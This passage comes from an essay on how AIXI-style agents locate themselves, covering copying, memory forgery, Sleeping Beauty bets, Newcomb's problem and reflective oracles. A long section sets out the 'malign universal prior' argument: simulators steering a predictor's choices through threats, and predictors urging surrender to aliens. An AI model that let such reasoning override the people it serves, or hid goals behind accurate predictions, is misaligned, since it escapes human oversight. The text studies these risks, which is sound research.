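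A slot-centred agent that has to learn about its world behaves even more oddly. Orseau gives it a mixture of worlds that all follow the copy-then-delete rules but assign the slots differently, and he gives copying and staying the same reward. He then forces it to follow a fixed policy for a long time. When he lets it choose, it continues with that policy forever, whether the policy was to copy or to stay. This is because the agent counts only worlds in which it has been in its own slot throughout. In nearly all of these, continuing the old policy will keep it there, while a new action might move it elsewhere for no reward.

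Orseau notes two interpretations of the copy-centred agent. It may care about all its copies, or it may expect to become one of them without knowing which. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, so we can't determine from the agent's behaviour which is correct.

### Memories that the world can change

Copying leaves each agent's record intact. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) consider an agent whose memory is part of the environment, and the environment can rewrite that memory at any time.

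An agent with unlimited computing power can detect some forgeries by working out what it would have done at each point in its recorded past. If the recorded actions differ, the record is false. But the environment can change the agent's memories without being caught by this test. It lets the agent act for a while, deletes the second half of the new memories, changes the last remaining observation and repeats the process. Every recorded action is still one that the agent would have chosen. Orseau and Ring prove that the number of undetected changes can grow in proportion to time.

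A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but they argue informally that an environment could still deceive a reward-seeking agent without limit. In some environments such an agent eventually stops exploring, and a program can then predict its behaviour and fabricate a past that matches it. An agent that always seeks new knowledge is harder to deceive because no program can keep predicting its actions. They think an environment could fool it only finitely often, although they haven't ruled out every kind of forgery.

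Memory loss can also make it worthwhile to act at random, which AIXI never does. In one of their theorems, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after every step. It records the agent's second action and from then on gives a reward only when the agent does something other than that action. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same state, so it never gets a reward, while an agent that tosses a coin between two actions gets one about half the time.

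If an agent knows that its memory is unreliable, it can't take its record as a starting point, and it may not even know how many cycles have passed. Orseau and Ring suggest that such an agent should ask how likely each environment is to produce its present memory state $m$ at some time or other:

$$P(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac1\Gamma\sum_{t\,:\,q\text{ produces }m\text{ at }t}\gamma_t,\qquad \Gamma=\sum_t\gamma_t.$$

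Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of date $t$. The date weights must shrink over time, or their sum would be infinite. One option they mention is $2^{-K(t)}$, which amounts to a pointer to the date.

Applied to Sleeping Beauty, this rule gives another range of answers. Heads produces her waking memory on Monday only, and tails produces it on both days, so

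$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{\gamma_1}{2\gamma_1+\gamma_2}.$$

If Monday and Tuesday have equal weight, the answer is 1/3. If Tuesday has half of Monday's weight, the answer is 2/5, and it approaches 1/2 as Tuesday's weight approaches zero. Orseau and Ring suspect that there is no uniquely correct way to assign such probabilities. The agent's own actions add a circularity, because its past choices depended on the policy it is now trying to work out. Orseau and Ring avoid this by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken.

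### Betting with Sleeping Beauty

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one even though together they lose money whatever happens. In *Beauty and the Bets*, Hitchcock (2004) uses a Dutch book spread over time to argue that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3. We need a model of Beauty's amnesia before we can find out whether AIXI is vulnerable to such a book.

One proposal, which earned a $500 bounty in an online discussion, treats the drug as replacing the agent. The environment starts a new AIXI with the edited record, runs it for the rest of the experiment and then gives the original agent whatever reward the new one received. Another participant thought that no special rule was needed, since a program can print the edited record. That is enough for prediction, but without the transfer of reward, Monday's agent would have no interest in Tuesday's rewards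 because they would arrive on a different stream, and the drug would be something like death instead of forgetting.

Suppose this agent uses a list pointer and gives heads a probability of 1/2 on waking. A bookmaker offers it one bet on Sunday and another at each waking.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −$13 | +$16 |
| Monday | +$11 | −$9 |
| Tuesday | No waking | −$9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

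At each waking, the agent treats its own choice as independent of the choice at the other waking. Let $p$ be the probability that it accepts now and $q$ the probability that it accepts at the other waking. Including the Sunday bet, its expected winnings are

$$\tfrac12(-13+11p)+\tfrac12(16-9p-9q)=1.5+p-4.5q.$$

Accepting adds a dollar whatever $q$ is, so the agent accepts at every waking and loses $2 for certain. If it refused both times, it would expect to gain $1.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the two wakings, because the agent does better by accepting at each one considered separately, but does worse by accepting at both than by refusing at both.

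The proposal's author at first added that AIXI would foresee this and refuse the Sunday bet. That is correct only if refusing it also cancels the later bets. If the bookmaker will offer those anyway, the agent foresees that it will accept them, gaining $11 on heads or losing $18 on tails. Its expected loss is then $3.50 without the Sunday bet and $2 with it, so it takes the Sunday bet even though it knows that doing so guarantees a loss.

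An agent with coordinate pointers avoids this loss. It gives heads a probability of 1/3, so a waking bet is worth $\tfrac13\cdot 11-\tfrac23\cdot 9$, or about −$2.33, and it refuses. In general, the agent accepts if its probability of heads is above 0.45. In the earlier example where coordinates took 30 bits, a 28-bit search for Beauty's wakings gave heads a probability of 0.455 and a 30-bit search gave 0.400. This AIXI would therefore accept the bets and lose money with the 28-bit search, but refuse them with the 30-bit search.

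This doesn't show that 1/2 is the wrong credence. *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* calls betting arguments a red herring and gives a simpler example, in which Beauty can win $2 on tails or lose $3 on heads at each waking. If she always accepts, she gains 50 cents on average over the experiment, because tails pays twice. A halfer who considers one waking at a time expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. She could keep her credence and still accept if she considered that, on tails, she would make the same choice at both wakings. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* likewise argues that a causal decision theorist, who considers only what her present act brings about, can be exploited in such cases without having inconsistent attitudes.

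The usual betting arguments also assume that Beauty maximises expected winnings, as *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) points out. The Kelly rule, which gamblers use to make their wealth grow as fast as possible, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth instead. If Beauty stakes a fraction $f$ of her money on tails at even odds each time she wakes, she maximises

$$\tfrac12\ln(1-f)+\tfrac12\cdot 2\ln(1+f),$$

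which gives $f=1/3$. A Kelly bettor facing a single ordinary bet would stake that fraction if she thought tails had a probability of 2/3. But the calculation again assumes that Beauty counts the money from both wakings as hers, so it can't settle what an agent without that concern should do.

### The chocolate game

The blog post *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* extends its story of copying and shooting with three trades designed to exploit halfers. Omega, the powerful being who tosses the coin, makes the copies and shoots one of them, offers these trades in chocolate bars. You don't know which of the possible people you are, even after the shooting.

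| Trade | Not copied | Copy that dies | Copy that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the copying | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Before the shooting | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
| After the shooting | −2 | Dead | +2.1 |
| Total | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |

At the halfer's odds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the opening trade is worth $\tfrac12\cdot 2-\tfrac12\cdot 1.9=0.05$ bars, and the trade between the copies is worth $\tfrac14\cdot 1-\tfrac14\cdot 0.5=0.125$. The post assumes that the odds return to even after the shooting, which makes the last trade worth 0.05. Someone who accepts all three trades gains in none of the three positions and loses in two.

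But the return to even odds is the mistake that the commenter corrected. The probability of being the survivor is only 1/3, so the last trade is worth

$$\tfrac23\cdot(-2)+\tfrac13\cdot 2.1\approx -0.63,$$

and the halfer refuses it. The uncopied person keeps two bars and the copies end up with losses, as one would expect from an ordinary gamble.

With coordinate pointers, the agent starts by giving each of the three people a probability of 1/3. It refuses the opening trade, which is worth about −0.6, and accepts the other two. It also avoids a sure loss.

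No other choice of pointers would help Omega. Let $u$, $d$ and $s$ be the prior weights of the uncopied person, the doomed copy and the survivor. Accepting the opening and closing trades requires

$$2.1s>2u>1.9(s+d),$$

so $d$ must be less than about $0.11s$. But the trade between the copies is attractive only if $d$ is more than $0.5s$. An agent that keeps its weights fixed and updates by Bayes' rule will therefore refuse at least one trade. The post's author asked whether it matters if everyone knows in advance which copy will survive. That could give the survivor a short pointer and so a larger $s$ from the start, but the same inequality applies.

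So the game works only against agents that recalculate their pointers halfway through, which AIXI doesn't do. Another commenter added that AIXI wouldn't care about the other copies' chocolate. This is true, but the calculations above don't assume otherwise, since each person values only the bars he might receive.

### Adam and Eve

In a story from *Anthropic Bias*, Adam and Eve know that if they have sex, Eve may become pregnant, and they would then have billions of miserable descendants. A serpent argues that the risk of pregnancy must be less than one in a billion, because if billions of people followed, Adam and Eve would be extremely unlikely to find themselves the first two. SSA supports this reasoning if the reference class includes all humans.

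AIXI in Eve's position would reject it. Suppose her percepts make her certain that she is Eve, and she thinks she is equally likely to be fertile or infertile. Both hypotheses use the same pointer to Eve, so they keep equal weight. A program can't use a pointer that picks from everyone who will ever live, because the length of that list depends on her choice, and the program must print her present percepts before it reads that choice. If Eve values sex at 1 and creating the billions at −10, the expected value of having sex is $1-\tfrac12\cdot 10=-4$, so she abstains.

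The problem becomes harder if Eve's descendants have the same percepts before the choice as she does, because anyone facing the choice may then be Eve or a descendant. The fertile and infertile Eves each have a weight of 1, and all the hypotheses about being a descendant have a combined weight of $m$. Each person gets 1 for having sex and loses 10 if she learns that she is a descendant or has created descendants.

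Suppose that everyone in this position gives in. An infertile Eve gains 1 by doing so, a fertile Eve loses 9 on balance, and a descendant gains 1, because she already exists and will suffer either way. The total advantage of giving in is

$$1-9+m=m-8.$$

If $m$ is above 8, giving in is the best choice for someone who expects everybody to give in. She reasons that she is probably a descendant and has nothing more to lose.

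Now suppose everyone abstains. Descendants can then exist only if something overrode Eve's decision. A program needs some number $b$ of extra bits to describe this override, so the weight of being a descendant falls to $m\cdot 2^{-b}$. With $m=80$ and $b=10$, that is about 0.08, so the advantage of giving in is about −7.9 and everyone should abstain. If everyone gives in, the same numbers make the advantage +72, so either choice is correct if everyone makes it.

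AIXI's formula provides no way to choose between these two outcomes, because it takes everyone else's behaviour as given. For agents that use reflective oracles to model one another, the outcome depends on which oracle they have. One objection to this analysis is that AIXI's prior doesn't add bits for the agent's own unusual actions. That is true from Eve's point of view, but to a descendant, her decision is an event in the environment, so a program that changes it needs a longer description. Nobody has proved how long that description would be, so the numbers are only illustrative.

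### A theory that leaves out the credence

These cases suggest that an agent's behaviour depends on what it values and on how it connects its choice to its copies' choices. Armstrong (2017) goes further in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* and argues that we can work out the right action without anthropic probabilities.

At each waking, his Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she considers what price $x$ she would want her later selves to accept. She knows that the coin is fair and that both wakings after tails will decide alike. If she adds up the money from all wakings, buying the coupon is worth

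$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x,$$

so she should pay up to £2/3. If she instead takes the average over the wakings in each world, it is worth $\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12-x$, and her limit is £1/2. An observer would take her for a thirder in the first case and a halfer in the second, though she never assigned a probability to heads on waking.

The most a selfish agent would pay for the coupon depends on whom it counts as itself. In the incubator version, either Beauty or Snow White exists after heads, and both exist after tails. If Beauty cares only about her own body, a heads world that contains only Snow White is worth nothing to her. The coupon's value to her at price £$x$ is then $\tfrac14(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)$, so she would pay up to £2/3. If she identifies with whichever psychologically identical person exists after heads, her limit falls to £1/2.

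Something like the reference class also reappears. Suppose Beauty cares about the average welfare of a population that includes $N$ other people. Setting the gain after tails equal to the loss after heads gives a limit of

$$x=\frac{2(1+N)}{4+3N}.$$

This is £1/2 when there is nobody else, about 65p with ten others, and close to £2/3 with many. SSA's credences shift in the same way when its reference class grows. Armstrong sees this shift as a difficulty with average welfare, where whom to include is at least a familiar question.

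The table shows why a person's bets don't reveal her credence. It gives the most she would pay for the coupon if she cares about the total money.

| Credence in heads on waking | Counts only the present coupon | Counts the coupons at all wakings |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| 1/3 | £2/3 | £4/5 |

A halfer who takes her other waking into account makes the same bets as a thirder who ignores it. A thirder who takes it into account counts the second waking twice, so she pays more for a bet than she would have considered it worth on Sunday.

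For agents that aren't identical, Armstrong introduces self-confirming linkings. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of choices that agents can make, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true when the agents believe it. For two copies, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming. If they instead believed "we will choose differently", they would reason from it in the same way and make the same choice, so that linking isn't self-confirming. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent willing to do the same. It then maximises expected value using only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

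This rule would protect Beauty from the bookmaker. With $p=q$, her expected winnings are $1.5-3.5p$, so she refuses the waking bets and keeps the favourable one from Sunday. The rule also leads Eve and her descendants to abstain if they care about one another, because they compare the outcome if everyone gives in with the outcome if everyone abstains.

A causal decision theorist can object that a belief about what other agents will do doesn't give anyone control over them. Armstrong accepts that some of his principles are less obvious than others, and he defends the general theory as useful rather than as the ideal theory of rational choice. His argument for the selfish cases relies on a principle that causal decision theorists may reject, though he suggests they would want everyone to follow it.

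The theory seems better as a guide to designing agents than as an account of AIXI. Armstrong doesn't need credences because he lets the value of a choice depend on all the copies together. AIXI varies only its own action and multiplies each reward by a probability, so its credence still matters, as the threshold of 0.45 showed. AIXI's definition also doesn't specify which kind of selfishness it has. By the Sunday calculation, Beauty would pay up to £1/2 under Orseau's copy-centred rule, because it averages over copies.

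### Newcomb's problem

The same question about copies arises in Newcomb's problem, where the other copy may be a prediction. A reliable predictor shows you a box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since your choice can't change what is already in the boxes. AIXI should do the same, because its actions are inputs that don't affect its beliefs about the past.

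Wyeth tentatively suggests that a causal agent would do better than this if the predictor works by simulating it. The agent couldn't tell whether it was the real one or the simulation, and if it were the simulation, its choice would cause the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. He thinks this uncertainty would make the agent act as functional decision theory recommends. That theory tells an agent to choose as though it were setting the output of its algorithm wherever the algorithm runs, and so to take only the closed box.

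Let $s$ be the probability that the agent is the simulation. Taking only the closed box gains $1 million for the real agent in that case, and costs $1,000 if the agent is real. The agent should take one box if

$$1{,}000{,}000\,s>1{,}000\,(1-s),$$

that is, if $s$ is above 1/1,001. For AIXI, this means that a pointer to the simulation can be almost 10 bits longer than the pointer to the real agent and still change the decision.

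But the calculation assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich, and AIXI wants only the reward on its own channel. If the predictor switches off the simulation as soon as it has chosen, the simulated AIXI gets nothing either way. Only the real case then affects the choice, so AIXI takes both boxes no matter how likely it thinks it is to be in a simulation. If the simulation continues and pays out from simulated boxes with fixed contents, taking both earns an extra $1,000 there too.

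Wyeth's suggestion therefore needs something like the rule for amnesia, under which one agent receives the reward that another earns. An engineer could build an agent that values the real agent's winnings wherever it runs, and a small doubt about being a simulation would then be enough for the suggestion to work. The suggestion also fails if the predictor can work out the agent's choice from its code without running it, because then there is no simulation that the agent could be. Wyeth regards such cases as engineering problems and thinks they would be rare, because it is usually very hard to tell what a program will do without running it.

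## When the simplest location is inside a simulation

The simulation in Newcomb's problem made no difference to AIXI, because it did not affect AIXI's reward. Simulators who control the agent's percepts are a greater threat, since they can reward or punish it directly. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may give such simulators most of the weight whenever someone uses it to make an important decision. People who accept the argument call the prior "malign". If they are right, AIXI's way of locating itself would distort its ordinary predictions as well as its answers to puzzles.

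### From short programs to simulators

The argument relies on the universal prior ignoring running time. A program that runs a whole universe for billions of years can be shorter than one that describes a single room. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020), which explains the argument in detail, lists four kinds of program that could predict what a person will type next. The program could simulate the person and her surroundings, the whole Earth, or our universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and print what they say she will type.

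The last program could still be the shortest, however roundabout it sounds. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which every letter of a command must appear ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to use tenfold letters only for the command that runs ordinary Python, and to write the rest normally. Any safety features of the tenfold language no longer apply to the rest of the program.

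A universe containing simulators might take few bits to describe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. He allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for an instruction to read a certain cell at regular intervals. He rounds the total to 16 bytes and thinks that 10 to 1,000 bytes is a reasonable range for universes that produce agents with goals. The size of the starting pattern is the weakest of these guesses, since nobody has shown that such a small pattern leads to intelligent life.

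Suppose that intelligent life evolves there, spreads and discovers that its physics is very simple. It can work out that programs which run its universe have substantial weight in the universal prior. It can't tell where a given program reads its output, but it can work out which places are shortest to specify and write to many of them. It searches for other universes where somebody is using the universal prior to make an important decision, simulates that user, and writes exactly the percepts she has received so far. Programs that read from those places will fit all her evidence. When the decision comes, the simulators change what they write to influence it.

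For AIXI, each of these programs is a world with a pointer to the place where the simulators write. The simulators could make AIXI's reward depend on whether it does what they want. Christiano notes in the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that even a civilisation that attempts the project with a probability of only 1% loses less than 7 bits.

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly for years and then changes must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu replies that the universe's inhabitants decide to make the change, and their decision follows from the universe's rules and starting pattern, so the program's text doesn't specify the change.

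### Comparing the code lengths

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) calls the agent's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. It quotes a comparison by Dai, who assumes that both have the same laws of physics, $P$. If $I$ stands for a universe's starting conditions and $s$ for the pointer, the two hypotheses have lengths of about

$$\text{ordinary: } K(P)+K(I_P\mid P)+K(s_P\mid P,I_P),$$

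$$\text{simulated: } K(P)+K(I_A\mid P)+K(s_A\mid P,I_A).$$

The laws cancel out of the comparison, and so do the starting conditions if they are about equally simple. The simulators' technology needs no extra description because it develops from the starting conditions. The comparison therefore depends on the pointers. Dai supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, each with about the same weight as the real Predictoria, so that together they far outweigh it. As with the presumptuous philosopher, this argument works if the pointers are coordinates but not if they pick from a list. Wyeth likewise told a reader that running a trillion simulations need not multiply the weight by a trillion.

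If the two universes have different laws, the simulators must also choose which universes to imitate. Suppose they choose each universe with the probability that the universal prior assigns it. Singling out our universe then takes as many bits as describing it directly. The table uses the earlier estimates of 16,000 bits for our physics and 340 for a place and time, and Xu's 16 bytes for the simulators. The other figures are invented.

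| Part of the hypothesis | Ordinary location | Simulated location |
|---|---|---|
| Our universe | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Place and time of the sensor, and how to read it | 2,340 | – |
| Simulators' universe and where they write | – | 128 |
| Their decision to take up the project | – | 10 |
| Which important decision-maker to imitate | – | 40 |
| Total bits | 18,340 | 16,178 |

The simulated location is simpler by 2,162 bits. But if the simulators' universe takes 1,000 bytes to describe instead of 16, the ordinary location is simpler by 5,710 bits. The two are equally simple when that description takes about 286 bytes, which is well within Xu's range.

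Xu is more confident than this because he compares the 16 bytes with the information in the agent's percepts, which he estimates at a million bytes or more by the time of an important decision. But both hypotheses need most of that information, because the simulators also have to single out this agent's history from all the others they could imitate.

The conclusion depends mainly on the 2,340 bits. An ordinary program could just as well read percepts from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust as from an agent, so it has to use bits to specify a sensor on a robot. The simulators are interested only in agents that make decisions, so their program is already restricted to agents and needs no extra bits for this.

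### An honest program with the same shortcut

The margin of 2,162 bits is probably far too large, because ordinary programs can use the same shortcut. Wyeth points out that if the physics of Adversaria produces intelligent life, it also provides a short description of intelligence. An ordinary program could use that description to find agents in our universe, so specifying the robot's sensor can't take many more bits than specifying the simulators' universe.

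In the discussion with Christiano, Michael Cohen proposes an even more direct rival. This program searches universes for data that people use to make important decisions, picks one such stream and prints it faithfully to the end. It is an AIXI program with a list pointer whose reference class is important decision-makers. Cohen gave these rough estimates of what each program needs:

| Requirement | Bits |
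|---|---|
| Agents with goals emerge | 18 |
| The program hasn't yet started its output | 18 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 |
| They decide to change the ending | 5 |
| Total for the simulators | 96 |
| Honest search for important data | 30 |

On these figures the honest program has $2^{66}$ times the weight of the malign one. Christiano replied that the simulators don't need such a lucky guess. A program could search many universes for a conspicuous pattern, which civilisations would build so that such a program would find it. Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits and lowered his figure from 40 bits to 25. His first impression was that a search for such patterns and a search for important data would differ in length by only 8 to 15 bits. The two decisions in the table still put the simulators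 at a 20-bit disadvantage, equivalent to one civilisation in a million taking up the project, which Christiano thought surprisingly low.

Cohen also argued that the simulators can't know how their world affects the output, since for every program that prints a 1 in some circumstance, an equally short one prints a 0. Christiano answered that the same ambiguity halves the weight of honest programs too. If the simulators guess the encoding wrong, their output won't match the user's past percepts, so the user will already have discarded that program.

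So they disagree by at most a few dozen bits, and changing the universal machine can easily make a bigger difference. Xu thinks this helps the simulators, because they can concentrate on users whose machine gives the simulators' own universe a short description. If between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a machine, ignoring the rest saves the simulators 20 to 30 bits. Caring only about the most important thousandth of decisions saves another 10. But these savings are also guesses, and an honest program might be able to make some of the same restrictions. The comparison shows that simulators could control AIXI's predictions on some machines, but it doesn't show that they would on most.

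### Would the interventions cancel or come to light?

Different simulators would want different things, so their influence might cancel out. Xu replies that one simple civilisation may have most of the weight, because each extra bit needed to describe a rival halves that rival's share. Even a hundred equally simple civilisations could avoid wasting their efforts if each intervened with 1% probability. They might also bargain without communicating, by working out what the others would accept.

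A reader of Wyeth's 2025 post objected that the agent can't learn what the simulators want just from being in a simulation, because being in some simulation is compatible with anything we might see. Wyeth answered that if only one civilisation runs such simulations, Solomonoff induction will predict its values, though this may be difficult in practice. Wyeth added that if many do, they may still share some aims.

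Another objection is that the agent will notice when no intervention comes. Wyeth expects simulators to intervene at pivotal moments, which are short to describe. Fewer than $2^k$ moments have descriptions shorter than $k$ bits, so these moments must eventually become rare. Each one that passes without an intervention is evidence against the simulators, and the agent should eventually learn that nobody will intervene, though this could take many years.

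Dai suggested that the simulators could avoid losing probability weight by stopping each simulation after an intervention and using the computer for a new one, starting from a history without any interventions. This would save computing power, but each new simulation needs its own pointer, and Kraft's inequality limits the pointers' total weight. The weight of interventions after a given date must therefore approach zero as the date gets later.

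In a review of Xu's post, the AI researcher John Wentworth argued from the theorems about prediction that malign programs lose their influence if they keep using it. In the example above, the bound limits the agent's total prediction shortfall to about 12,700. Christiano replied that the simulators may need only one false prediction, about a decision that the agent can't recover from or get feedback on.

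As in the example of the cliff, AIXI also gets no evidence about actions it never takes. Wyeth remarks that simulators' threats may stay credible for longer than their promises. A broken promise is visible, but a threat is never tested if the agent obeys. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 0.5 per cycle and could raise it permanently to 0.51 by publishing a discovery. In a simulated world, publishing would bring zero reward forever. If $p$ is the probability of that world, AIXI stays silent when

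$$0.5\,p>0.01\,(1-p),$$

which is true if $p$ is above about 2%. The agent could then obey forever without seeing anything that lowers $p$. The simulators don't need to control most of the prior to change what AIXI does.

### What can the simulators work out?

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The simulators live in a computable universe, but the universal prior is incomputable, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate someone using an approximation. But if the approximation includes their own universe, the simulation must contain a copy of itself, which runs more slowly than the original. The simulators may then see what they should have written only after it is too late to write it.

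A sensible user also wouldn't choose an approximation that waits for slow programs to run whole universes. In nostalgebraist's view, the simulators can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and they have no influence over the practical prediction methods they can reason about.

A reader answered that people often influence processes that they can't simulate. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what will impress the officials without simulating the government and the other nine experts. Chess programs also play quite well when they assume that moves far ahead are random. Another reader considered a version with reflective oracles, which would let simulators and users reason about each other exactly. He suspected that the simulators could then send only random noise, since each side's choices would depend on the other's. The first reader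 thought that some information could still get through. Nobody in the discussion produced a formal model that would settle the question.

Exact AIXI removes part of this difficulty, because the programs in its mixture receive its actions as input. The simulators wouldn't have to calculate AIXI's choices if they could find where the actions enter their world. They would still have to work out what those choices lead to in the real AIXI's universe, or they wouldn't know which ones to reward.

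Bounded agents can't run the simulators' universe, so the simulators could influence them only through the agents' own reasoning about it. Xu suggests that the problem may therefore not arise in practice. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy disagrees in another review of his post. She thinks the problem threatens any sufficiently powerful agent that prefers simple hypotheses about its own percepts and can estimate what kinds of civilisation arise in simple universes. She imagines wizards summoning a brilliant being to save their world. The being wonders why it is the "Holy One" rather than a milkmaid or a clump of water, concludes that simulators must have chosen its point of view, and sets out to do what they want.

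In the discussion of Wentworth's review, Christiano wrote that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. It arises when an agent is much weaker than the agents in its hypotheses, a situation its builders should want to avoid for other reasons.

LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Malign Prior Arguments*, lists nothing newer than Wyeth's post of April 2025, and readers' replies to that post return to the bounded case. One reader proposed limiting Solomonoff induction to programs below a certain length and running time, and noted that the usual bound on errors still holds. Another objected that the bound covers only total error, so a program with its own goals could predict well and choose when to be wrong. These limits would exclude most simulated universes, but the objection applies to any program that can plan, whether or not it contains a universe.

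### Too little anthropic reasoning, or an unusual kind?

Wyeth at first rejected Christiano's argument. He thought reasoning with the universal prior was correct, so if it assigned a high probability to being in a simulation, people should too, and there would be no attack to worry about. He also thought the simulators gained nothing, since their program still had to specify the right planet.

Wyeth changed his mind after conversations at a conference with Demski, Garrabrant, Kosoy and Sam Eisenstat. He was persuaded by the point that Solomonoff induction doesn't expect to be running on a computer. People know that anything reasoning about our universe is part of it, so they aren't surprised that their percepts come from a brain rather than a dust cloud. Under AIXI's prior this is surprising, and simulators who care about reasoners would explain it. He compares this to telling a dualist to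 believe in God because a thinking creator would explain why he is a thinking being and not a rock.

He still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because very late times may take too many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and want to use it to influence universes they will never see. The agent must also be able to work out what they want.

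*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) argues that the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior. In its main example, humanity asks an honest predictor whether to fight an alien civilisation or accept its demands. The predictor reasons that simulating such a decisive moment takes few resources, so it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore predicts that surrender will turn out better. A farmer on a surrendered planet objects that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence a predictor. Like Beauty and the Prince, the farmer and the predictor can agree about what the universe contains and still disagree, because each is asking about a different location.

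An agent that counts observers by SIA could make the same mistake if there are enough simulations. For AIXI, a single simulation can be enough if its location has a short description. AIXI already does anthropic reasoning, in that its explanation of why it has these percepts and not others affects its beliefs about the world. The problem is that it includes stars and dust clouds among the places it might have been, and weights those places by the length of their pointers. Kosoy's proposed fix, infra-Bayesian physicalism, removes the pointers from the hypotheses, but Christiano doubts that this would be enough.

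Matolcsi proposes weighing each possibility by how much depends on the decision. A choice about a real war affects far more than the same choice in a simulation that takes little compute, so he would act almost as if he were in the real world, even though he thinks he may well be in a simulation. AIXI can't reason this way, because it values a reward from simulators exactly as much as a real one.

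## Agents built to include themselves in their hypotheses

AIXI's prior gives it no reason to expect that it is running on a computer. Several theorists have designed agents that could expect this. Their designs expand AIXI's hypotheses to include machines as powerful as the agent, the agent's own actions, or the computation that produces those actions, but most of these agents still need a pointer.

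### An oracle that can toss a coin

AIXI is incomputable, so it can't appear in the programs it uses as hypotheses. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that letting these programs consult an ordinary oracle, such as one that solves the halting problem, doesn't help, because the predictor built from them becomes harder to compute than any of them and still can't appear in its own hypotheses.

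Letting a machine predict machines like itself also creates a paradox. A program could query an oracle about whether the program will print a 1 with probability above 1/2, then print a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no, which makes either answer wrong.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to avoid this contradiction. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this machine print a 1 with probability above $p$?", where the machine may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$.

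Suppose the oracle returns yes to the contrary program with probability $x$. The program then prints a 1 with probability $1-x$. If $1-x$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to return yes every time, making $1-x$ equal to 0. If $1-x$ were below 1/2, the oracle would have to return no every time, making $1-x$ equal to 1. The only consistent value is therefore 1/2. If the program used a threshold of 70% instead, the oracle would return yes 30% of the time, and the program would print a 1 70% of the time.

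Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose mixture is over machines that can consult a reflective oracle. These machines can compute the mixture's own predictions, so a hypothesis can contain another reflective AIXI that models the first one.

The grain of truth problem is a long-standing difficulty in game theory. Suppose each of two players has a list of policies that the other might follow, and works out the best response to it. One player's best response may not be on the other's list. Adding it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore his best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list, and this can continue without end. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem by using reflective oracles to construct a suitable class of strategies. The class contains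 every computable strategy and the best responses of players whose beliefs cover the whole class.

They prove that if Bayesian players with such beliefs know the game they are repeatedly playing, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. When the game is unknown, they prove convergence for players that use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acting for a while as if it were true. Thompson sampling makes an agent explore, which AIXI may not do enough.

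The oracle also divides the probability that a machine never answers among its possible outputs, so each hypothesis's predictions add up to 1. A program can therefore represent the agent's death only by printing something like a permanently dark screen.

Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because some reflective oracles are limit computable, which makes the agent easier to approximate than exact AIXI. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would reason about improving itself.

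Reflective oracles let AIXI consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, but they don't determine which of those agents it is. A program that simulates three reflective AIXIs still needs a pointer to one of them, so the answers to the anthropic puzzles still depend on pointer lengths.

### Predicting one's own choices

Reflective AIXI still plans as AIXI does, on the assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an agent in 2023, called Self-AIXI, that instead predicts what it will do. It has one mixture over environments, $\xi$, and a separate mixture over policies that it might be following, $\zeta$. After a history $h$ it picks

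$$\arg\max_a Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h,a),$$

where $Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

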